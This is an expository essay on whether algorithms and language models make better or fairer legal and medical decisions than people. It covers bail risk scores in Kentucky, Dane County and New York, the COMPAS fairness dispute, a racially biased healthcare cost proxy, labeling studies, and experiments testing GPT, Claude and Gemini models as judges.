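Kentucky judges already knew whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high when a new law in June 2011 recommended that they not require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. The risk level came from 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points in total, and this method stayed the same under the new law. About 90 percent of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but just before the change judges had released only 32 percent of them without money bail, as McKay reports.

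A score of 13 counted as moderate risk and a score of 14 as high, so judges could now receive different recommendations for two nearly identical defendants. Albright compared cases on either side of this cutoff before and after the law. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. After accounting for this, she estimates that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in cases near the cutoff.

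She also looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needed a score to see that they were low risk, yet the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well, so judges have a reason to be too harsh. Once the legislature recommends release, it shares the blame if something goes wrong. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since the legislature's recommendation might also have changed judges' minds about what was right.

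Her result weakens one argument in the New York study. Kleinberg and colleagues considered whether judges were pursuing legitimate goals that the data did not record, such as protecting a defendant's job. They pointed to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which eight of 16 judges received bail guidelines based on predicted risk and made decisions that matched them more often than the other eight did. The argument was that judges who were already deciding as well as they could would have ignored the guidelines. But judges may also follow guidelines to protect themselves from criticism.

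The Kentucky study is more relevant to the second sense of "more moral", agreement with people's considered judgments, because it doesn't test whether the new decisions were more accurate. A judge who jails a low-risk person to avoid criticism is acting on self-interest rather than considered judgment. A rule that a legislature debates in advance may come closer to a considered judgment, but it may also just reflect a tight budget. One aim in Kentucky was to reduce the cost of jails. Changes to recommendations can also make decisions harsher. Albright cites a study of US immigration detention in which release rates fell by half after officials removed recommendations to release.

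### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The studies described so far rely on past records. A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested more directly whether a score helps, and its results are much less favorable to algorithms. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 1,891 cases from the trial. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A formula turned these predictions into a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant without it. The judge saw the score and recommendation only in randomly selected cases.

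A bail decision can be wrong in two ways. A false negative occurs when someone released without cash bail misses court or commits a crime. A false positive occurs when someone is required to post cash bail but would have attended court and committed no crime without it. False positives are hard to count because nobody sees what the person would have done without bail.

Randomizing which cases come with a score lets researchers compare false positives without counting them. Suppose 80 of every 100 defendants would behave well if released without bail. Because the assignment is random, this number should be about the same in both groups. If the judge releases 60 of these 80 people without seeing the score and 63 when shown it, false positives fall from 20 to 17. The researchers can observe the 60 and the 63, since these people went free and behaved well, so they can calculate the difference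 of three without knowing that the total is 80.

The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70 percent of cases without seeing it and in about 75 percent after seeing it. The score therefore had some influence, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions for any of the three outcomes.

They also asked what would have happened if the score had replaced the judge. A judge decided every case in the trial, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. Even so, using the score alone would clearly have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did. For new violent crime, the score's overall error rate would also have been higher.

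Finally, the researchers tested Llama 3, a language model Meta released in April 2024. They gave it the facts the score used, told it to act as a Dane County judge, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was harsher than the judge and made more errors overall, with many more false positives. The model had not been trained on what local defendants did after release. It is also more than two years old, and far more capable models exist now, so its poor results are weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

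Deciding which errors are worse is a value judgment. Ben-Michael and colleagues express it as a ratio of how many times worse a false positive, here unnecessary bail, is than a false negative. For missed court dates, the judge did better than the score if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. For new violent crime, the judge did better if unnecessary bail was at least about a third as bad as the crime. At lower ratios, the data did not show which was better, and the score was not clearly better at any ratio they tried.

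The trial is therefore evidence against the claim that this score makes fewer errors than a judge. But people who disagree about how harmful unnecessary bail is do not fully share a standard for good bail decisions, so in some cases they could disagree about whether the judge was better, even given the same results.

### Why the studies disagree

| | New York City | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
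|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Simulation on past cases | Past overrides of a score | Randomized trial |
| Algorithm | Decision trees trained on local cases | Local points-based score | Public Safety Assessment; Llama 3 |
| Outcome | Missed court dates | Missed court dates or new arrests | Missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, separately |
| Strictness | Same for algorithm and judges | Same for algorithm and judges | Algorithm stricter than the judge |
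| Who did better | Algorithm | Algorithm, against 90 percent of judges | Judge |

Differences in strictness probably explain much of the disagreement. In New York and the mid-Atlantic city, the researchers compared judges and algorithms that released the same number of people, so they differed only in whom they released. In the Dane County cases where the judge did not see the score, the score recommended cash bail about 36 percent of the time, while the judge required it 25 percent of the time.

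The choice of threshold matters a great deal when the outcome is rare. Only about 5 percent of the Dane County defendants committed a new violent crime. If both kinds of error count equally, a rule that never required bail would be wrong about 5 percent of the time. A rule that required it in 36 percent of cases would be wrong at least 30 percent of the time, however well it ranked people. The score could therefore have ranked defendants better than the judge did and still led to worse decisions because its threshold was in the wrong place. The trial doesn't show whether that happened, but it does show that a court can adopt a score that predicts reasonably well and get worse decisions because somebody set the threshold badly.

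The algorithms also differ, in that the New York model was trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases, while the Public Safety Assessment uses the same few weights in more than 40 counties. Fitting a tool to local defendants may matter more than making it complex. Complexity is probably not the main reason for the different results, since the simple score in the mid-Atlantic city predicted almost as well as decision trees like those in New York.

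The two studies also examined slightly different decisions. The New York study treats each defendant as either released or jailed. The Dane County trial compares cash bail with release without it, and some people given cash bail pay it and go home. The trial's results are also interim, covering about 40 percent of the enrolled cases.

Angelova and colleagues compared 62 judges and found that only a few beat the algorithm. The Dane County analysis treats the judge as a single decision maker, so it cannot show whether a score would help weak judges and hinder strong ones. If the judge there resembled the best tenth of judges in the mid-Atlantic city, the two results would be compatible.

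None of these studies tests whether a machine can be right about a moral question that most people get wrong, which is the most ambitious sense of "more moral". The law set the goal, and the algorithms predicted which defendants would undermine it. If it is unjust to jail unconvicted people for what they might do, even perfect predictions would only make an unjust practice more efficient.

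## Training data that carry human bias or answer the wrong question

The labels that a model learns from often record how institutions treated people, which can differ from what those people did or needed. Courts have used risk scores that count arrests as crimes, and hospitals have used a score that uses patients' medical bills to measure illness. Even labels made specially for a model can be wrong, because people asked to describe what is in a picture may give different answers from people asked to judge whether it breaks a rule.

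### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is one of the most widely used commercial risk-scoring tools in US criminal justice. In Broward County, Florida, most people who entered the jail filled in a questionnaire for it. The software then calculated a score from 1 to 10 for each person, using more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history but not race. The county used the score mainly to help decide whom to release before trial.

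In 2016 the nonprofit news organization ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and searched public records to see what the defendants did next. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted people as reoffending if they had a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. The main comparison covers 7,214 defendants and treats any score of 5 or more as high risk, although COMPAS calls scores from 5 to 7 medium.

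| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Among those with no new arrest, share labeled high risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Among those with a new arrest, share labeled low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Among those labeled high risk, share with a new arrest (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased, because among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. Age and criminal record explain part of this gap. Chouldechova (2017, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*) calculated that in this group, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After adjustment for age, sex, current charge and prior record, they were still 1.7 times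 as high.

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias. Its defense rests on the last row of the table, which shows that a high-risk label meant about the same thing for both groups. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that individual scores did too. Among defendants with a score of 7, 60 percent of white and 61 percent of Black defendants were arrested again.

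Both sides calculated correctly but answered different questions. A judge who sees a high-risk label wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely he is to get that label anyway.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that a score generally cannot satisfy both sides when the base rates differ. Her argument uses an equation that holds for any group and any method of labeling people high or low risk:

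FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who don't reoffend but get a high-risk label.
- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend, so p/(1−p) is the number of people who reoffend for each person who doesn't.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of high-risk labels that are correct, so (1−PPV)/PPV is the number of wrong high-risk labels for each correct one.
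- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people who reoffend but get a low-risk label, so 1−FNR is the share of reoffenders the score catches.

Suppose a score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In a group with a base rate of 50 percent, 500 people reoffend and the score labels 300 of them high-risk. Since 60 percent of high-risk labels are correct, the score also wrongly labels 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40 percent.

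In a group with a base rate of 30 percent, 300 people reoffend and the score correctly labels 180 of them high-risk. It also wrongly labels 120 of the 700 people who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is only 17 percent, even though a high-risk label is just as likely to be correct as in the other group and the score misses the same share of reoffenders.

Better programming cannot remove this conflict. If high-risk labels are equally likely to be correct in two groups with different base rates, the groups must differ in their false positive rates, their false negative rates or both. The main exception is a score whose high-risk labels are never wrong. The same arithmetic applies to judges, who also favor one kind of fairness over another but rarely have to say which. The conflict is therefore no reason to prefer judges to a machine.

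Neither measure is a reliable test for discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a malicious official who wants to release every white defendant. In each racial group, 20 percent would reoffend, and the official jails anyone with a risk score above 30 percent. He uses criminal records to give Black defendants scores of 10, 20 or 40 percent, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20 percent. Each score is correct on average for the people who receive it, yet the rule jails only Black defendants.

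Unequal false positive rates don't prove discrimination. If one group has a larger share of high-risk people, an honest official who applies the same cutoff to everyone will usually produce a higher false positive rate in that group.

Many later studies used ProPublica's data, but Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important problem with the two-year samples, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The conflict between the two kinds of fairness doesn't depend on those percentages, because it arises wherever base rates differ.

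### What equal error rates would cost

Chouldechova calculated the effect of lowering the score's false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate while keeping high-risk labels equally accurate for both groups. The score would then miss about 70 percent of Black defendants who reoffend, up from 28 percent. She suggests that it may be better to let the accuracy of high-risk labels differ somewhat between the groups, for example by using a different cutoff for each.

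Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the downside of using different cutoffs. They trained a new model on data from 3,377 Broward County defendants to predict arrests for violent crime within two years, again without using race. They compared several rules that would each jail 30 percent of defendants.

A single cutoff for everyone prevented more violent crime than the other rules compared, but it jailed 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people with no later arrest for violence, it jailed 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants. Equalizing these last two rates would have increased violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7 percent and given 14 percent of jail places to people the single cutoff would have released. Jailing the same share of each racial group would have increased violent crime by 9 percent.

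These estimates come from one county and a fairly small sample. Equality can require a smaller sacrifice elsewhere. In the New York bail study, releasing equal shares of each racial group lost little of the algorithm's benefit. The calculation also assumes that the only options are jail and release. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a county could instead release defendants with social services or community supervision.

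Whether equal false positive rates justify a 7 percent increase in violent crime is a value judgment. Some victims of the additional crimes might belong to the group that the change is meant to help. But a Black defendant who would not have reoffended has a strong complaint if his risk of wrongful detention is more than twice a white defendant's.

### Arrests record policing as well as crime

ProPublica and Northpointe both treated a new arrest as a new crime. Chouldechova warns that this could mislead either of them. She cites FBI figures showing that US police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes, so some people who seemed not to reoffend probably did.

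Undetected crime is a bigger problem when police catch offenders in some groups more often than in others. Suppose 40 percent of released defendants reoffend in each of two neighborhoods, and police arrest three-quarters of the offenders in one but half in the other. The re-arrest rates will be 30 and 20 percent. A model that predicts arrests accurately will rate people in the first neighborhood as 50 percent riskier, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

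Arrest records may exaggerate crime by Black people for some offenses but not others. There is ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offenses. Some researchers have therefore recommended using only arrests for violent crime, where police have less freedom to decide whom to pursue.

In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested that recommendation with police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. Within the same state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault.

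The main reason was that arrest rates were lower in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may devote fewer resources to less serious violence against Black victims, or that communities with a history of discriminatory policing may be less willing to cooperate with police. Either way, a score trained on arrests for robbery and assault could understate the risk some Black offenders pose, and their victims might well be Black too.

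The study covers only crimes that police knew about, so it cannot show how many others went unreported. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that these records alone are not enough to correct the labels. They also found that arrest rates varied widely by type of crime, so a score could severely underestimate the risk of reoffending for some groups, such as sex offenders.

Restricting the label to violent crime also makes prediction harder, because violent crimes are rarer. ProPublica found that COMPAS was right 20 percent of the time when it predicted a violent crime, compared with 61 percent for crime in general. Missed court dates are a more reliable label, because the court knows who failed to appear, but they are a poor measure of who is dangerous.

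Records that are too biased to train a fair model may still help expose bias. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants challenge their sentences with statistical evidence of racial disparities. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes a free tool for producing such evidence from Redo.io, a nonprofit Komarla founded. The tool searches 95,000 prison records for similar cases and compares their sentences by race. Conventional software does the calculations, and a language model explains the results in a report that a lawyer must check.

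In a test, human evaluators gave 30 reports a score of 0.80 out of 1 for explaining the margins of error but only 0.61 for explaining the limits of the sample size. The records omit misdemeanors, charges that did not lead to conviction and sentences that did not involve prison, so a comparison of prisoners could miss discrimination in the earlier decisions about whom to arrest, charge and imprison.

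### Medical cost as a proxy for medical need

Researchers cannot say exactly how far arrest records misrepresent crime, because nobody has a full record of it. In healthcare, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared a proxy with a much better measure of what it stood for. The study examined a commercial tool that selects US patients for care-management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

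The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Health systems then treated the patients with the highest predicted costs as those with the greatest need.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile for the program. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score, so they had to be sicker to get the same chance of help.

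The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected for the program rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Testing the algorithm only against costs, the label it was trained to predict, would have revealed little evidence of racial bias.

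The bias arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work, that some Black patients distrust the health system and that some doctors treat them differently. They cite an experiment in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor. An algorithm that predicts spending accurately will rate patients who face these obstacles as healthier than they are.

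### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients with the same method, again leaving out race. The models differed only in the label they predicted. The first predicted total cost, the second only the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, which better care might avoid, and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

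| Label | Share of the group who are Black | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Choosing health as the label almost doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also found more illness, so in this case treating racial groups more equally did not conflict with finding the sickest patients. However, the selected patients accounted for less of the total spending. That is a loss to a health system that runs the program partly to save money, though expensive patients are not always the ones whose costs it can reduce.

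No label is neutral. A count of chronic conditions doesn't measure how severe each one is or how much it affects the patient's life. The ideal label would be how much each patient would benefit from the program, but nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the program. Choosing patients by need assumes that the sickest people benefit most, but a patient whose illness no longer responds to care may benefit less than a healthier one.

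Human review did little to correct the algorithm. Doctors saw additional information about patients who scored above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the program. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, which was not statistically different from the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9 percent. Administrative rules also affected enrollment, so the doctors were not solely responsible.

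The results came from one hospital, but the algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and changed nothing else, the excess fell by 84 percent to 7,758. The researchers later offered free help with removing bias from other healthcare algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, a summary from the US healthcare research foundation NIHCM.

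*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) attributes the original failure to gaps in knowledge. It argues that the data scientists may not have realized how strongly unequal access to care affects cost, compliance staff may not have known how to check for bias, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect poor access. Better training for these groups might have helped, but it probably would not have been enough. Predicting cost was standard industry practice, and the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it. Developers who knew about unequal access would still have had a commercial reason to use cost as the label.

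### Describing a fact or judging a violation

Developers can pay people to label examples instead of relying on arrests or bills, but the labels then depend on how the developers phrase the question. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with four invented rules, each prohibiting three features.

| Dataset | Features that break the rule | Extra violations with factual labels |
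|---|---|---|
| Photos of clothing | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Less than 8 percentage points |
| Photos of meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; too little fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Photos of dogs | Large; poorly groomed; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Online comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Less than 8 points |

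Each dataset contained 2,000 photos or comments. Twenty online workers answered factual questions about each photo or comment, such as whether a dog was large, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation whenever a worker said at least one prohibited feature was present. Another 20 workers saw the rule, decided whether the photo or comment broke it, and then marked which features justified their decision.

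The factual questions produced more violations in all four datasets, although the two methods should logically agree because the rule depends only on the three features. The difference was statistically significant for 38 percent of the individual meals but only 3.5 percent of the comments. It was significant for 63 percent of the meals on which the workers answering factual questions often disagreed.

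The counting method can't fully explain the difference. It counted a violation if any one of three answers was positive, so a single careless answer could inflate the total. But workers who had seen the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features when the researchers examined each feature separately. Missing context doesn't fully explain the difference either. When the researchers told another group that, for example, the clothes were for an office or school, the factual labels still differed from the judgments. Asking workers for their reasons before their decision made no significant difference.

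Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. Calling a medium-sized dog large is a small error in a description, but it could cause the dog's owner to lose an apartment. People who judge violations may treat a false accusation as worse than a missed violation, while people who describe a photo treat both errors as equally bad. Factual labels leave out this value judgment, so a model trained on them can't learn it.

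The researchers trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested how well they predicted people's judgments about new examples. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people saw none. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from randomizing 20 to 40 percent of the labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training data. For online comments, asking labelers the right question improved accuracy by 5.5 percent, compared with 2.1 percent from switching to a larger model without changing the labels.

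The models were small by current standards, and the stakes for the workers were low. Judges' and doctors' training might make their descriptions and judgments more consistent with one another. The effect may also be reversed in some settings. Balagopalan and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they first estimated how likely he was to have committed the act. The experiment therefore shows that the question people are asked matters, but not that every model trained on facts will be too harsh.

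People can also disagree about which labels are right. Someone who wrote a rule against large dogs might say the lenient workers failed to apply it. Balagopalan and colleagues don't settle this question, but they point out that many legal systems don't require people to decide each fact before reaching a decision. Juries usually give a verdict without reporting separate findings, and US Supreme Court justices vote on a case before one of them writes down the reasons.

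A stronger objection to training on human judgments is that people may not give everyone the same benefit of the doubt. A judge might excuse one defendant's borderline violation and punish another defendant for the same behavior, and a model trained on those decisions would learn the prejudice along with the leniency. Prejudice against a social group is unlikely to explain the results for meals and dogs, but it could easily affect labels about people.

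Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting judgments under conditions designed to limit such bias, rather than copying past decisions or avoiding judgment. The labels would then be closer to considered judgments, but collecting them would be expensive. The researchers paid about $24,000 for labels on 8,000 simple photos and comments. Candidates in the Polish judicial exam spent up to six and a half hours on a court file. At that rate, collecting 20 judgments on each of 2,000 files would take 260,000 hours.

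## Language models in the role of judge

A language model has already learned from court opinions and legal textbooks, so a researcher can describe a case and ask it for a ruling without first collecting thousands of new labels. In most experiments so far, language models have followed the law more strictly than human judges did, and their answers have varied less. Whether this makes their decisions more moral depends on why judges depart from the law.

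In law, formalism means following rules strictly, and equity means correcting the result of a rule when it would be unjust in a particular case. Suppose a prisoner has 30 days to file an appeal, and it arrives on day 31 because the prison held up his mail. A formalist rejects the appeal, while a judge who cares about equity may accept it. In *The Law of Conservation of Judgment*, Surden (2024) traces formalism in English-speaking countries back at least to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Formalism's most ambitious supporters imagined laws that a machine could apply without bias or human judgment.

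### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulates an appeal in a war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. GPT-4o received the facts, the relevant law and summaries of earlier decisions, and had to affirm or reverse the lower court's ruling.

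The experiment varied whether the description of the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, and whether the lower court's ruling followed or departed from precedent (earlier decisions on the same legal question). Comparing the four versions shows how much each factor affects the outcome.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Only about eight judges saw each version, so the size of their response to sympathy is uncertain.

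Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. Neither approach worked. GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited.

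They suggest two possible reasons for this. The first is that models learn from court opinions and textbooks. Judges don't always give their real reasons in their opinions, and textbooks describe an ideal in which judges follow the law and never make it. Models therefore learn how judges justify their decisions, which may not be how they reach them. This makes court opinions an imperfect proxy for judges' reasoning, much as arrest records are for crime. The second reason is that developers train their models to respect the law, which could discourage the models from considering anything else.

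### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), repeats an experiment that Klerman and Spamann (2024) ran on 61 federal judges. In a fictional lawsuit over a car accident, the court must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. The accident happened in one state, and both parties live in the other.

Which law applies depends on where the court is. Wyoming has a clear rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, and its courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both parties live. Their experiment had eight versions, which varied the court, the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic.

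GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. They followed Wyoming's rule in about 77 percent of cases and South Dakota's standard in fewer than half.

Posner and Saran caution that a departure from the law is not always a mistake. A standard gives judges some discretion, which they may use to avoid a result they consider wrong. That explanation is less convincing in Wyoming, where the rule left little discretion. Sympathy does not explain the departures either, because neither GPT-5 nor the judges favored the more sympathetic party.

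Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law matters less than we thought*, found that judges leaned somewhat toward the plaintiff, which could reflect a moral view about compensating injured people. But judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident, as if they were in Wyoming, which looks more like habit or error than mercy.

Posner and Saran tested other models too. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the results.

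| Decision maker | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout departed from the law about as often as the judges did. Few people would conclude from this that these models have a deeper sense of justice than GPT-5, so the judges' departures don't prove that the judges were wise.

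The two most recent models in the table were also the strictest, so progress in AI seems to have made models more formalist and less like judges on this one narrow legal question. But Klerman and Spamann's experiment was public before GPT-5 came out, so its training data may have included it.

### Law or justice, but not both

The car accident case has an answer that most lawyers would call correct. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied cases in which a legal rule conflicts with justice. They ran six experiments with short hypothetical cases, collected about 50,000 decisions, and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ordinary people and legal professionals, including judges.

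Katz and Zamir found that people balanced law against justice, but the models did not. The models largely ignored justice in their decisions and reasoning when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'.

The models could therefore take justice into account, at least when told to, but they did not give some weight to each side. In practice, whoever writes the instructions would make much of the moral decision. Under one instruction, the model would reject every late appeal, including the one that the prison delayed. Under the other, it might accept any late appeal from someone with a good case, so deadlines would matter little.

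The models became somewhat less formalist when Katz and Zamir asked them to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what judges would decide, but they remained far more rigid than people. Posner and Saran tried similar prompts without success. Both teams tested GPT-4o, so their results probably differ because of the cases or the wording of the prompts.

Language models may apply a strict standard even when judging what is fair. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, which describes Katz's research, reports an experiment about contracts in which one side had fallen on hard times. People sometimes gave up their legal rights or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legal and right.

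All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models may be better at balancing law and justice, but the car accident results give no reason to assume that models become more flexible as they improve.

### When consistency repeats a mistake

Katz and Zamir also found much less noise in the models' decisions than in people's. Less noise means that people with equivalent cases get the same result, which is an advantage only if the rule is good, since a bad rule would give them all the wrong result.

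Suppose 1,000 prisoners file their appeals late, and rejecting the appeal is the just decision in 950 of these cases. A machine that always enforces the deadline decides 950 cases correctly. Suppose human judges recognize 60 percent of the cases that deserve an exception, but make unjustified exceptions in 10 percent of the others. They decide 30 of the 50 exceptional cases and 855 of the 950 ordinary ones correctly, for a total of 885, which is 65 fewer than the machine.

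If the rule is instead unjust in 300 of the 1,000 cases, the machine decides 700 correctly and the judges decide 810 correctly, 180 of the exceptional cases and 630 of the ordinary ones. Under these assumptions about the judges, the machine does better only if the rule is unjust in fewer than one case in seven.

The totals don't show who bears the errors. Even when the rule is good, the 50 prisoners who deserve an exception are certain to lose before the machine, whereas each has a 60 percent chance of winning before a judge. Appealing to another copy of the same model would not help them. However, a consistent mistake is easier to correct, because changing one instruction changes every later decision. Somebody has to notice the mistake first, though, and disagreement between judges is one way people discover bad rules.

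Using several models may not solve the problem. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models from six companies with 500 people on 25 questions about what the law should consider reasonable. The questions included how many minutes a traffic stop should take and how many days the government can detain an immigrant before removal. About half of the people gave reasonable amounts, and the rest gave ideal ones. Each model answered every question 20 times.

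The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers but varied less. Some models occasionally turned a flexible standard into a fixed rule by repeatedly giving the same number. Overall, the models' answers were more favorable to the government and to corporations than people's. They were also closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated respondents.

If most models lean toward the government, a majority vote among them will too, for the same reason that a vote among judges fails when they share a misconception. But Patel and colleagues gave the models almost no context in these questions and told them not to show any reasoning. The researchers call their findings initial, and models might behave differently with a full case file.

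### Sentences compared with the average judge

Human noise is best documented in sentencing, and models seem to reduce it there as well. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a separate Israeli study from the University of Haifa, compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers prompted the models with and without example cases, and also tried asking them to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'.

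The study also reports that every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. It treats this as evidence of greater accuracy, arguing that a model closer to the average is also closer to any plausible correct sentence.

That conclusion does not always follow. The three judges from earlier give four, six and eight years when the right sentence is four. Their average is six years, and their sentences are on average 1.3 years away from it. A model that always gives seven years has no noise and is only one year away from the judges' average, so it looks more accurate than they are. But it is more biased, because it is three years away from the right sentence, while the judges are on average two years away.

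The study's conclusion is more plausible if the judges' average sentence is close to the right one, but the experiment cannot show whether it is. An earlier pilot study from Haifa, *Comparing AI and Human judges*, found that models' predicted sentences correlated strongly with those in real court cases. This is evidence that models have learned how courts punish, but not that the courts' sentences are right.

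### Irrelevant details and skilled arguments

A model that ignored a defendant's charm in one experiment may still be biased in other cases. Irrelevant details seem to sway models more when the law doesn't fix the answer, as with the amount of damages or the length of a sentence.

Liu's study of five models tested the halo effect, in which one impressive trait affects unrelated judgments. In earlier research, people made prestigious companies pay about three times as much as ordinary ones for the same discrimination. The models made them pay between 1.6 and 3.1 times as much. People also gave high-status offenders sentences about eight months longer than low-status ones. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor who stole from patients about a year more than a receptionist who did the same. The other models that answered gave the two offenders sentences that differed by about three months or less, and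 some gave the receptionist the longer one.

Another test concerned the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to see people as more moral because someone has wronged them. Liu described a student who lent a classmate her iPad, and in one version the classmate broke it. That version raised people's ratings of the student's character by about 0.5 points on a nine-point scale, and the models' ratings by 0.5 to 1.9 points. The effect was larger in four of the five models than in people.

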